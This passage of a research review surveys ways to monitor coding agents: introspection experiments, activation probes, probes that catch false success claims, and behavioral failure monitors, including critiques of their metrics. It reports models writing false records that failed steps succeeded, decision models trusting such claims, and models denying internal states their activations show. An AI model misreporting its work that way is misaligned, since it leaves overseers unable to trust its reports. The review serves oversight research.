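In every run with a usable answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed. In the smaller comparison, Mistral-7B reported a change in about 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. Two of the other models gave too few usable answers to draw firm conclusions from.

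The activations did contain the missing information. Linear probes trained on them distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. At the deeper layers Ferrara tested, probes made no errors on 48 held-out examples. The signal therefore reached layers close to the output, but it didn't affect the answer.

The alteration did lower Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence that nothing had changed, from 0.858 in sham runs to 0.620 in altered runs. Confidence alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). This signal is modest, and Ferrara selected it as the strongest of eight, but it shows that a model's stated confidence can contain information that its yes-or-no answer lacks.

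The comparison with probes is somewhat unfair, because the probes learned from labeled examples and the models had none. The result also depends on the task and on where researchers make the change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered, and trained a probe to answer the same question.

| Stage of training | Layer altered | Model's answer | Probe |
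|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 11.1% | 98.3% |
| Released base model | 0 | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| Released base model | 6 | 37.7% | 83.1% |

*Share of answers that named the right sentence. Guessing gives 11.1%.*

So the same model can seem quite good at reporting its internal state or almost unable to, depending on the layer. Ferrara also tried several layers on three of the models, but these models still performed at chance when asked whether something had changed. When Ferrara asked which layer had changed, the models said in 967 of 1,184 altered runs that they couldn't name one.

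Rubin and colleagues' probe is also easy to overinterpret, because it was right 37.2% of the time even before OLMo had received any training. An alteration leaves a trace because of how the network passes information along, whether or not the network has learned to use that trace. Even a model that learns to report such an obvious trace may have little access to the rest of its computation.

### Ratings of an internal state

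A supervisor might instead ask for a rating, such as how focused the agent is on a scale from 0 to 9. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each of which held 100 ten-turn conversations. They trained probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) and compared each probe's reading with the model's own rating of that state.

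The ratings did respond to the internal states. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32. For example, Llama 8B's rating of its wellbeing mostly followed the probe for interest. Larger models' ratings were no more specific to the state being rated than smaller models' ratings.

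Asking the question also changed the state. The probe's reading after the question differed from its reading after the next ordinary message by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the reading just as much. Where ratings and probes had a clear positive relationship, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading afterwards. Asking in a copy of the session would avoid disturbing the working agent, but the rating would still mostly reflect the copy's state after the question.

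Over the ten turns, the models' average rating of their own focus rose while the focus probe's reading fell. The change in focus occurred mainly at the start and was no longer significant without the first turn. The result still shows that a model can rate itself as more focused while an internal measure of its focus falls.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested self-reports from agents during a task, without altering their activations. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each tool call, they rated their strain from 1 to 7. They also had a tool that was described as resetting their "internal processing state" but only returned a message. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, though none of the study's 200 runs succeeded.

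A neutral status check had a much smaller effect. Most of the drop came from the tool's description, and it persisted in two of the four models even when the prompt told them to ignore such language and report only their progress. The ratings didn't track progress on the task, which is what a supervisor wants to know, though they might still reflect some internal state that the description had changed. If a harness tells an agent that its context is now "refreshed", the agent may report that it understands the task better when it doesn't.

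### Evidence for a working mechanism

The best evidence for introspection comes from studies that trace how a report arises. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Gemma3-27B has internal features that respond to many kinds of injected concept and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected the difference between the two concept vectors in both directions. A single bias toward "yes" can't explain this, because reversing a vector that pushes the model toward "yes" should push it toward "no".

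The ability to detect an injected thought appeared only after the main phase of training. Before that, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials with no injected thought, about as often as in trials with one. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability emerged when the model learned to prefer better answers to worse ones.

Later training may also hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma3-27B's rate of detecting injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 24.1% of trials.

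Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, also found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied by default that anyone had injected a concept, even though its activations showed clear signs that it had detected the injection. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. A model's denial may therefore depend more on the prompt than on what the model can detect.

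Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. In three models from different families, they injected a concept at one of ten positions or not at all. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two other heads helped select the position. When the researchers redirected the latter to a different position, the models most often named that position. This is direct evidence that the reports depend on internal processing. The models named the right position in 44–66% of injected trials, on average, but the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials.

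Zou and colleagues reject Singh and colleagues' contrast between introspection and detecting something unusual. They argue that noticing an internal change counts as introspection if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't merely translate the change into words. This dispute is partly about definitions, and it matters less to a supervisor than whether losing a belief would set off the same detector.

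### Training models to report on themselves

Models can learn to make reports that they don't make by default. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered runs and 400 sham runs. In a test with new alterations, the fine-tuned model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, whereas the original model had answered "no change" every time. But the test altered the same layer in the same way as the training had, so it doesn't show that the model could report other internal events.

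Hahami and colleagues trained models to identify the altered sentence in a list. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved from an average accuracy of 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing gives 10%. They also tested it on a task it hadn't trained on, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Its best average was 52.2%, up from 30.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so this average is weak support for their claim that the skill transfers. Accuracy did reach 100% at the best setting, so there may be some transfer under narrow conditions.

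Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can give accurate reports about itself without being trained on such reports. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training examples showed the choices but not these preferences. In a separate session, the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave to each feature.

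| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Match between choices and the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Match between reports and the model's actual choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

*Both rows are correlations.*

Early on, the model made good choices but described its reasons badly. A coding agent could also do competent work but explain it badly, so a bad self-report doesn't prove that the agent no longer understands its task.

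Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal sign that a report is grounded. They estimated how much each part of the additional training contributed to the choices and to the reports. In 32 pairs of models that made similarly good choices, the two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Accurate reporters seem to use much of the same information for both tasks, and the test can detect this without examining the reports' content.

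The result comes from a narrow setting, and most of the smaller models never learned to report accurately. The preferences were also part of the model's weights, the permanent settings that training changes, whereas a coding agent's belief about the ledger comes from text it has read during the session. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also concerns learned behavior. It describes an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviors, trained across many models with known planted behaviors.

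Other training aims at honesty. One method is to fine-tune a model to admit its factual mistakes, then give it a secret objective and question it afterwards. This might help with an agent that receives two failed refund test results and reports that the tests passed. It wouldn't help with an agent that has lost the instruction to leave the customer database alone, because that agent can't detect that it has anything to admit.

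### Why a lost belief is a different event

Concept injection makes the activations represent bread when the text doesn't mention it, and the model can detect this mismatch. Lindsey warns that the situation is unnatural and that it is unclear how the results carry over to normal use. There are reasons to think they carry over poorly to an agent's loss of understanding.

When compaction deletes the instruction about the database, the model computes new activations from the remaining text, and nothing about them is abnormal. Even a model with perfect introspection could only report, correctly, that it has no such instruction, because it no longer has an earlier state to compare with the present one.

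Another of Lindsey's experiments shows why that earlier state matters. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations beforehand, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. The model apparently used its earlier activations to decide whether the word was its own. Woolford and Suzuki's agents could not do this after compaction, because the activations from their earlier work were gone. When one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no hook, it had only the summary to rely on.

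Introspection is more likely to work when the lost fact is still in the context window. If an agent overlooks its note about cents among similar text, its activations may contain some trace of the note or of the conflict with its current belief. Training might teach the agent to report that trace, as Ferrara's fine-tuned model learned to report an alteration. The training examples would have to come from real sessions in which researchers know what the agent overlooked, because training on artificial changes to its activations might teach it to detect only those changes.

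Researchers could also build training examples by deleting known instructions from saved sessions. An agent trained on them might learn to recognize summaries that look incomplete, such as those that describe what to build but list no restrictions. Its warnings would be useful, but they would be based on the visible text, so a second model reading the same summary could give them just as well.

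## Reading the agent's state from its activations

A harness that can read an agent's activations doesn't have to rely on the agent's self-reports. Ferrara's linear probes, for example, detected alterations that the models didn't mention. A harness could run a probe at every step of a coding job and alert the supervisor when the reading conflicts with what the agent writes or does.

### How a linear probe works

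After each layer, a language model has a vector for every token, usually containing a few thousand numbers. A linear probe uses one of these vectors to estimate a single property, such as whether the current code passes its tests. Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the model on many examples and record the vector *h* at a chosen layer and token.
2. Label each example 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The labels have to come from outside the model, for instance from a test suite.
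3. Fit a weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant *b*, so that the result is close to 1 for examples labeled 1 and close to 0 for the others: $$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$
4. Test the probe on tasks that were not in the training data.
5. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels as a control.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and researchers have four recordings in which they know whether the refund agent takes the ledger to be in cents (label 1) or dollars (label 0). The fit gives *w* = (2, −2) and *b* = 0.

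| Recording | *h* | Label | *w·h + b* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | (4, 3) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| C | (1, 2) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| D | (3, 4) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

Neither number alone is enough to tell cents from dollars. The first, for instance, is 2 or 4 in the cents recordings and 1 or 3 in the dollar recordings. But the first number is larger than the second in every cents recording and smaller in every dollar recording, and the weights capture that difference. For a new recording of (5, 3.5), *w·h + b* is 3 and *p* is 0.95, so the probe classifies it as cents. Larger weights would fit the four recordings even more closely, so the fitting procedure usually penalizes them.

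A probe has thousands of weights and can memorize its training examples, so researchers test it on new ones. They should hold out whole tasks, because two attempts at the same task share much of their text and the probe could score well just by identifying the task. If they train the probe on shuffled labels, its AUROC should fall to 0.5. A higher score would suggest that test data had leaked into training. A probe that passes both checks may still have learned something the researchers didn't intend, such as how hard the task is.

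### What the activations reveal about the code

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained probes on 22,714 coding runs by two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models made up to ten attempts at each of 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with a median of 52 steps per run. The researchers recorded activations at every fifth token in five layers. After each edit, they saved the code and checked four properties:

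- **Well-formed:** the code parses or compiles.
- **Fully correct:** it passes the benchmark's test suite.
- **Partly correct:** it fails fewer tests than at the start of the run.
- **Regression:** it fails at least one test that it passed at the start.

Each label then applied to everything the model wrote until its next edit.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
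|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Fully correct | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Partly correct | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

*AUROC of the probe at the best layer.*

With shuffled labels, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.51. The weak results for well-formed code on SWE-bench Verified probably reflect a shortage of malformed programs, since over 92% of the programs there were well-formed. The probes generally did best in the middle layers. For Qwen on Verified, the AUROC for full correctness was 0.65 at the first layer, 0.83 at the 31st and 0.75 at the last.

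These probes estimate the state of the code, not the agent's beliefs about it. A supervisor would learn the most when the two conflict, such as when the activations indicate a regression but the agent writes that everything works. Silva and colleagues didn't look for such conflicts or compare the probes with a classifier that reads the session's text. If an agent has just run a failing test, a harness could find the failure in the text without a probe.

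The researchers also trained probes on Laguna's activations to predict the state of the code up to 50 steps later. For full correctness, the AUROC started at about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro, fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, then leveled off slightly above chance. Silva and colleagues call this predictive range the "latent programming horizon" and conclude that agents represent programs they haven't yet written.

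The result has simpler explanations than a plan. The median run contained only two edits, so the code may often have been unchanged 25 steps later. On an easy task, the code is also likely to end up correct whatever the agent is planning. The result shows that activations can help predict later code, but it is weak evidence of a plan.

### When the agent's record is false

An agent's record may list a step as successful when it actually failed. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested how decision models handle such records. A decision model reads the goal, the agent's record of its past actions and the current state of the environment, then gives a probability for each option, such as stopping or continuing. It writes no text, and developers use it because it is faster and cheaper than having a language model write out each decision.

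In one example, the goal was to turn on Wi-Fi. The record listed a tap on the Wi-Fi switch and a note that the goal was complete, but the screen showed that Wi-Fi was still off. The decision model gave stopping a probability of 0.65. A probe trained on the model's activations for other goals gave a probability of 0.00 that the step had worked.

The researchers built five versions of each of 1,235 situations to separate the record's influence from the environment's. The situations came from real Android screens, simulated household tasks and a simulated online shop. In four versions, the record listed a step that had either worked or failed, and either included an explicit claim of success or didn't. In the fifth, the agent hadn't yet attempted the step. When the step had failed but the record claimed success, four decision models still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53–100% of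 cases.

The researchers then compared a probe on the model's activations with the model's own score for stopping, moving on or buying, to see how well each detected whether the step had worked.

| Setting | Own score, all cases | Probe, all cases | Own score, success claimed | Probe, success claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.63–0.69 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Household tasks | 0.72–0.92 | 1.00 | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
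| Online shop | 0.55–0.72 | 1.00 | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

*AUROC on apps, tasks or goals not used in training. Ranges are across three open models.*

The last two columns give the stricter comparison, because every record in them claims success and only the environment differs. On phones, the models' own scores were barely better than guessing, while the probes still detected many of the failures.

The perfect scores in the other two settings are less impressive because a failed action there leaves distinctive text, and a simple classifier based on that text also scores 1.00. On phones, the failure is only implicit in a long screen description, and a classifier based on the screen's words scored 0.59. A more capable model might have done better with the same text. In a later phone simulation, a 9-billion-parameter language model used as a judge helped the agent about as much as the probe did.

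To see why the output ignored the evidence, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues swapped activations between paired situations, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in the decision each swap reproduced. In a 32-layer model on the phone tasks, a swap at layer 24 reproduced 60% of the environment's effect but only 25% of the claim's effect. A swap at layer 30 reproduced 62% of the claim's effect. Evidence from the environment therefore reaches the point of decision before the claim does, and the claim becomes more influential in the last few layers.

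This illustrates a limit that Silva and colleagues acknowledge in their own probes, which can detect information in the activations that the agent doesn't act on. A probe for the refund agent might correctly indicate cents while the agent writes code in dollars. A supervisor who saw only the probe's reading would conclude that the agent still understood the ledger.

Models also write false records themselves. When a 9-billion-parameter model summarized failed steps in phone tasks, it reported success in 39% of cases, even though the unchanged screen was visible to it. Decision models declared the task complete in 77–94% of cases when given one of these false summaries, and in 26–48% when given an accurate one.

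Woolford and Suzuki's agents also trusted false summaries, but nothing in their context contradicted those summaries until they reread Pi's code. Before then, a probe would have had little to detect.

### Using a probe to stop mistakes

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also used the probe to check agents' decisions as they ran. Whenever the decision model chose to stop, move on or buy, the probe estimated how likely it was that the last step had worked. If the estimate was below a threshold, the harness blocked the choice. To get enough failures, the researchers made many actions fail silently, including 30% of the actions that mattered in the household and shopping tasks.

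| Check | Phone simulator | Household tasks | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| Probe trained on examples from the same setting | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |
| Random blocking at a similar rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
| Probe trained on the artificial pairs | – | 58.2 | 2.5 |

*Share of tasks completed, in percent.*

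The probe was the only check that helped in all three settings. Asking the model worked as well as the probe in the phone simulator and the household tasks, and needed no access to activations. In the household tasks, random blocking also did nearly as well, because about 80% of the checked steps had failed, so trying again was usually right.

Blocking a mistake doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix it. In the online shop, the agent often did something else after a blocked purchase instead of selecting the missing option, and it bought less overall. A supervisor might handle a blocked purchase better, but the experiment didn't include one.

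### Failure, difficulty and lost understanding

A probe that predicts failure may only be detecting that a task is hard. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations from the end of a question, before the model had written anything. These probes couldn't have been detecting a loss of understanding, because the work hadn't started, but they still predicted success on math problems with AUROCs above 0.7 for several models.

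*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that early probes on coding agents could barely distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task, even on runs from Silva and colleagues' dataset.

Longer reasoning seems to make the signal harder for a linear probe to read. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on math problems at three levels of reasoning effort and predicted whether the majority answer among five samples would be right.

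| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

*The last two columns give AUROCs.*

As the model became more accurate, its failures became harder to predict. At high effort, a small neural network recovered most of the lost predictive power, which suggests that the information was still there in a form that a linear probe can't use. But the same kind of network did worse than the linear probe at predicting the model's success rate on another set of math problems.

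Part of the drop may also have a simpler cause, since with more reasoning the result depends more on what the model does after the probe takes its reading. On coding problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.71 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort. The researchers didn't take readings during the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would get worse over a long job.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied activations from the reasoning itself. They took two Qwen3 models' wrong solutions to hard math problems and repeatedly restarted the model from points along each solution. This let them distinguish problems the model couldn't solve even from the beginning, solutions that one step had made unrecoverable, and solutions the model could still have rescued at the end. A solution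 made unrecoverable by one step most resembles an agent losing track of its task, although the step may be an ordinary mistake rather than a lost belief.

The probe was a small neural network that read activations from every step, so it was more flexible than a linear probe. It distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 or 0.78.

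With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe for the larger model wrongly passed 81% of the solutions that one step had spoiled, compared with 47% of those that the model could still have rescued. It therefore did worse on the failures most like a loss of understanding. However, a probe with a different training design, using the same activations, rated the spoiled solutions as worse than the rescuable ones, so the activations alone don't determine this pattern.

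The researchers also trained probes to find the step that spoiled the solution. For the smaller model, the main version of the probe came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the solution. None of ten training runs beat this rule, though an average of five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points in one configuration.

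Subhnil and colleagues caution that their labels for the decisive step are noisy and that the probes often took their final reading from an earlier step than intended, so a better probe might succeed. For now, a supervisor who gets a warning from such a probe would still have to find the mistake.

### Labels, transfer and access

Every probe needs labeled examples, and some properties are harder to label than others. Silva and colleagues could get labels automatically by running a benchmark's tests after each of 79,480 edits. Developers of an ordinary codebase would have weaker labels, because it has no hidden test suite that defines the right answer.

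Labeling the step at which a run went wrong is even harder. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) labeled steps in simulated tasks by having the agent continue from each step many times and recording how the continuations ended. For a 52-step coding run, eight continuations from every second step would require 208 partial runs.

Probes trained on labels from one setting may not be much use in another. When Silva and colleagues applied their probes for full and partial correctness to the other benchmark, their AUROCs fell from 0.71–0.84 to about 0.62–0.78. That is fairly good, but the models and the harness stayed the same. The probes for well-formed code fell to near chance.

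In *Claim Laundering*, a phone probe trained on artificial examples scored only 0.63 on real screens. In the online shop, a probe trained on artificial pairs blocked 95% of purchases, and the agent did worse than with no check. Training on 480 examples from the agent itself fixed the problem, and 148 were enough for the household tasks.

A different model needs a new probe, because its activations have their own dimensions and meanings. A change to the harness can also make a probe less accurate if it alters the text the model reads. A team that relied on a probe would therefore have to collect some new labels and retest it after each major update.

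Developers could instead train the model on the same labels so that it uses the evidence. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a decision model on 2,755 examples from phone tasks, which cut its rate of wrong decisions after false claims of success from 91% to 47%. The fine-tuned model's own score then detected failures better than a probe on the original model. But the improvement didn't carry over to household or shopping tasks until the researchers added examples from those settings.

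A probe also needs access to the activations, so in practice only people using open-weight models and companies running their own models can use one. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found the same trust in false records in Jev, a commercial decision model, but couldn't probe it. A developer who uses a closed coding agent would depend on the provider to run the probe and share its readings. Computing power is a much smaller obstacle, since the probe in *Claim Laundering* added at most 2% to response time.

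### A probe for a forgotten constraint

None of these studies trained a probe to detect that an agent had forgotten an instruction. A probe would be of little use if compaction had deleted the instruction, but it could help when the instruction is still in the context and no longer affects the agent's behavior.

The training labels would have to distinguish forgetting from disobedience. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out that a model may recall a constraint correctly and still violate it. Researchers could ask about the instruction in a copy of the session and then observe what the original agent does:

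| In the context | Agent states it when asked | Agent obeys it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Intact |
| Yes | Yes | No | Known but not followed |
| Yes | No | No | Overlooked |
| No | No | No | Lost from the context |
| No | No | Yes | Lost, with no harm so far |

The examples would need to come from moments when the instruction matters. An agent writing documentation will leave the database alone whether or not it remembers the rule, so its compliance doesn't show that it remembers. Natural violations may also mostly involve a few rules. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tracked compliance over long sessions and found that Qwen 3.5 397B's compliance with one prohibition fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, while its compliance with the other four stayed at 90% or higher. A probe trained mostly on violations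 of one rule might learn to recognize that rule's subject.

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) demonstrate a method that could be used to build controlled examples. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan early in each of 80 simulated household tasks. They then replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and measured how far apart the activations were. The average distance fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. On unseen tasks, a linear model trained on the activations explained 85% of the variance in the later distances, compared with 58% for the number of steps.

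The shrinking distance doesn't prove that the model forgot its plan. The distance could also shrink because, after the first action, both versions contain more and more of the same text, including remarks by the agent that repeat parts of the plan. The versions also differ in length and in the position of every later token, so a probe could learn those differences instead. Mehta and Datta recommend adding filler as long as the plan to the version without it, and applying any other changes to both versions.

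For the database instruction, a suitable dataset could be built as follows:

1. Save sessions just before a step at which the agent might break the instruction. For the refund agent, this could be the point at which it starts to correct old records.
2. Continue each session several times. Record the activations after the agent has reasoned about the step but before it acts, and then label the result. Comparing continuations of the same session keeps the difficulty of the task constant.
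3. Make matched versions in which neutral text of the same length replaces the instruction. Remove later remarks that repeat the instruction from both versions.
4. Include sessions in which the user withdrew the instruction, so that the probe doesn't treat every change of course as forgetting.
5. Repeat this with many instructions and codebases, and hold out whole instructions and codebases for testing.
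6. Run a final test on ordinary sessions from the agent that will use the probe, and compare the probe with a language model that reads the same text.

An easier method may work without labels or activations. Before a risky step, the harness could restate the instruction in a copy of the session and check whether the agent changes its plan. An irrelevant reminder in a second copy would show how often the plan changes anyway. If only the restated instruction changes the plan, that instruction probably wasn't guiding the agent before.

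## Predicting failure from the course of a run

A supervisor who can't access an agent's activations can still see the agent's actions. An agent that opens the same file for the fifth time, or keeps rerunning a command that fails, looks lost. A behavioral monitor is a program that turns such signs into a risk score. It needs only the session log, so it works with closed models and doesn't rely on the agent's self-assessment.

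Researchers usually train these monitors to predict whether a run will fail. Published AUROCs reach 0.94, but much of that accuracy comes from recognizing hard tasks, which is little help in spotting a run that has gone wrong.

### Counting what the agent does

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, built a monitor to make benchmarks cheaper. It stops a run once the result looks nearly certain and records the predicted result. After every step, it computes several hundred numbers from the log so far, and 115 of them describe behavior:

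- how often the agent has viewed files, searched, edited and run tests
- what the latest step did and whether it produced an error
- when each kind of event first happened, and how many steps ago it last happened
- signs of stalling, such as repeated searches or a long stretch of reading without an edit, along with the length of the agent's messages
- which errors and test results have appeared, and whether the number of failing tests is going down

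Most of the other numbers summarize the wording of the task, the agent's actions and the tools' output. Two sets of decision trees then estimate the chance of success and the chance of failure, and the run stops if either estimate passes a threshold.

EarlyEval cut the number of steps by 13–26% on three benchmarks, and its predictions were right for 89–97% of the runs it stopped. Removing all the behavioral numbers shrank the reduction in steps on SWE-bench Verified from 26% to 16%. Removing any one group of them made almost no difference, so no single sign, such as repetition, seems essential.

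EarlyEval learns from other agents' runs on the same benchmark, so it can pick up which tasks agents usually fail. This is fine for benchmarking, but a supervisor's task is usually new, with no earlier runs to learn from.

### Modeling the order of actions

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, look at the order of an agent's actions. Their method, Automata, builds a small map of how agents usually move from one activity to the next:

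1. Label every message in the recorded runs with an activity, such as "search", "edit" or "execute".
2. Arrange the sequences in a tree, in which runs share a branch until their activities differ.
3. Merge all the points in the tree that follow the same activity into one state. The sequence search, edit, search then becomes a loop between two states.
4. Count how often each activity follows each state, which gives the probability $P(a \mid q)$ of activity *a* in state *q*.

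For the coding agent SWE-agent, the map has 25 states. The monitor replays a run on the map and measures the surprise of each activity $a$ in state $q$ as $-\log_2 P(a \mid q)$. If agents run something after half of their edits and search after 5% of them, the surprise is 1 bit for running something after an edit and 4.3 bits for searching. A classifier combines the surprise with other features of each state, including how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred. On complete runs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.941 for a set of customer-service tasks and 0.799 for SWE-agent.

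Cho and colleagues also tested a simpler live monitor, which mainly flags runs that keep cycling through the same states. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of failures, on average about a third of the way through the run. Of its warnings, 85.9% were correct, but 84.3% of all runs failed, so warning about every run would have been correct 84.3% of the time and had a slightly higher F1 (0.914 compared with 0.904).

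### Long runs and hard tasks

A long run can be a sign of a hard task rather than a bad run. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. An agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, because harder tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures. But when different agents were compared on the same task, failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones.

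The kind of work the agent did was more informative. Agents that gathered context before editing and did more testing succeeded more often on the same tasks. On one Django bug with a one-line fix, two agents took 37 and 36 actions. The first, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, edited the source code once and solved the task. The second, running on GPT-4, made 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

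These habits varied little from task to task, however. A monitor that picks up on them may just be recognizing a weaker model.

### Separating the task from the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues worked out how much of a monitor's AUROC comes from the run itself. They used datasets in which the same model attempts the same task several times.

Of all the pairs of one failed and one successful run, suppose $n_w$ share the same task and model and $n_c$ don't. The monitor ranks a share $A_{\text{within}}$ of the first group and $A_{\text{cross}}$ of the second correctly. Over all the pairs, the share is

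$$A_{\text{pool}} = \frac{n_w A_{\text{within}} + n_c A_{\text{cross}}}{n_w + n_c} = w A_{\text{within}} + (1 - w) A_{\text{cross}}, \qquad w = \frac{n_w}{n_w + n_c}.$$

$A_{\text{pool}}$ is the pooled AUROC, the figure that papers usually report, and $A_{\text{within}}$ is the within-task AUROC.

Two real Django tasks resemble the easy and hard tasks in the earlier example. An agent solved django-10914 in nine of ten attempts and django-10973 in only one of ten. A predictor that ignores the run assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second.

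| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The predictor ranks 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.900. Its within-task AUROC is 9/18, or 0.500. Here *w* is 0.18, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or 0.988.

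With only two tasks, same-task pairs still have some influence on the pooled AUROC, but in the researchers' main datasets their weight, *w*, was at most 0.00068. If $A_{\text{cross}}$ stayed the same, a monitor that went from guessing to perfection within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003. The pooled AUROC is therefore almost no evidence of whether a monitor can recognize a bad run.

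### What remains within a task

The largest dataset contains 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama-3 models. The researchers trained a predictor on the behavior and text of the first few steps and compared it with a "difficulty oracle" that uses only each model's failure rate on each task.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 steps | 0.686 | 0.543 |
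| First 10 steps | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 steps | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Among runs that lasted at least ten steps, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten, so the rise doesn't come from short runs dropping out of the later rows.

This rise did not appear in a second dataset of 67,074 runs by the stronger model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second step to the twentieth, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

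The published monitors, Automata and EarlyEval, did no better early in a run. The researchers rebuilt Automata from its description and got a pooled AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the original 0.799, but its within-task AUROC after one step was 0.507. They ran EarlyEval's released code on the second dataset, where its pooled AUROC was up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end.

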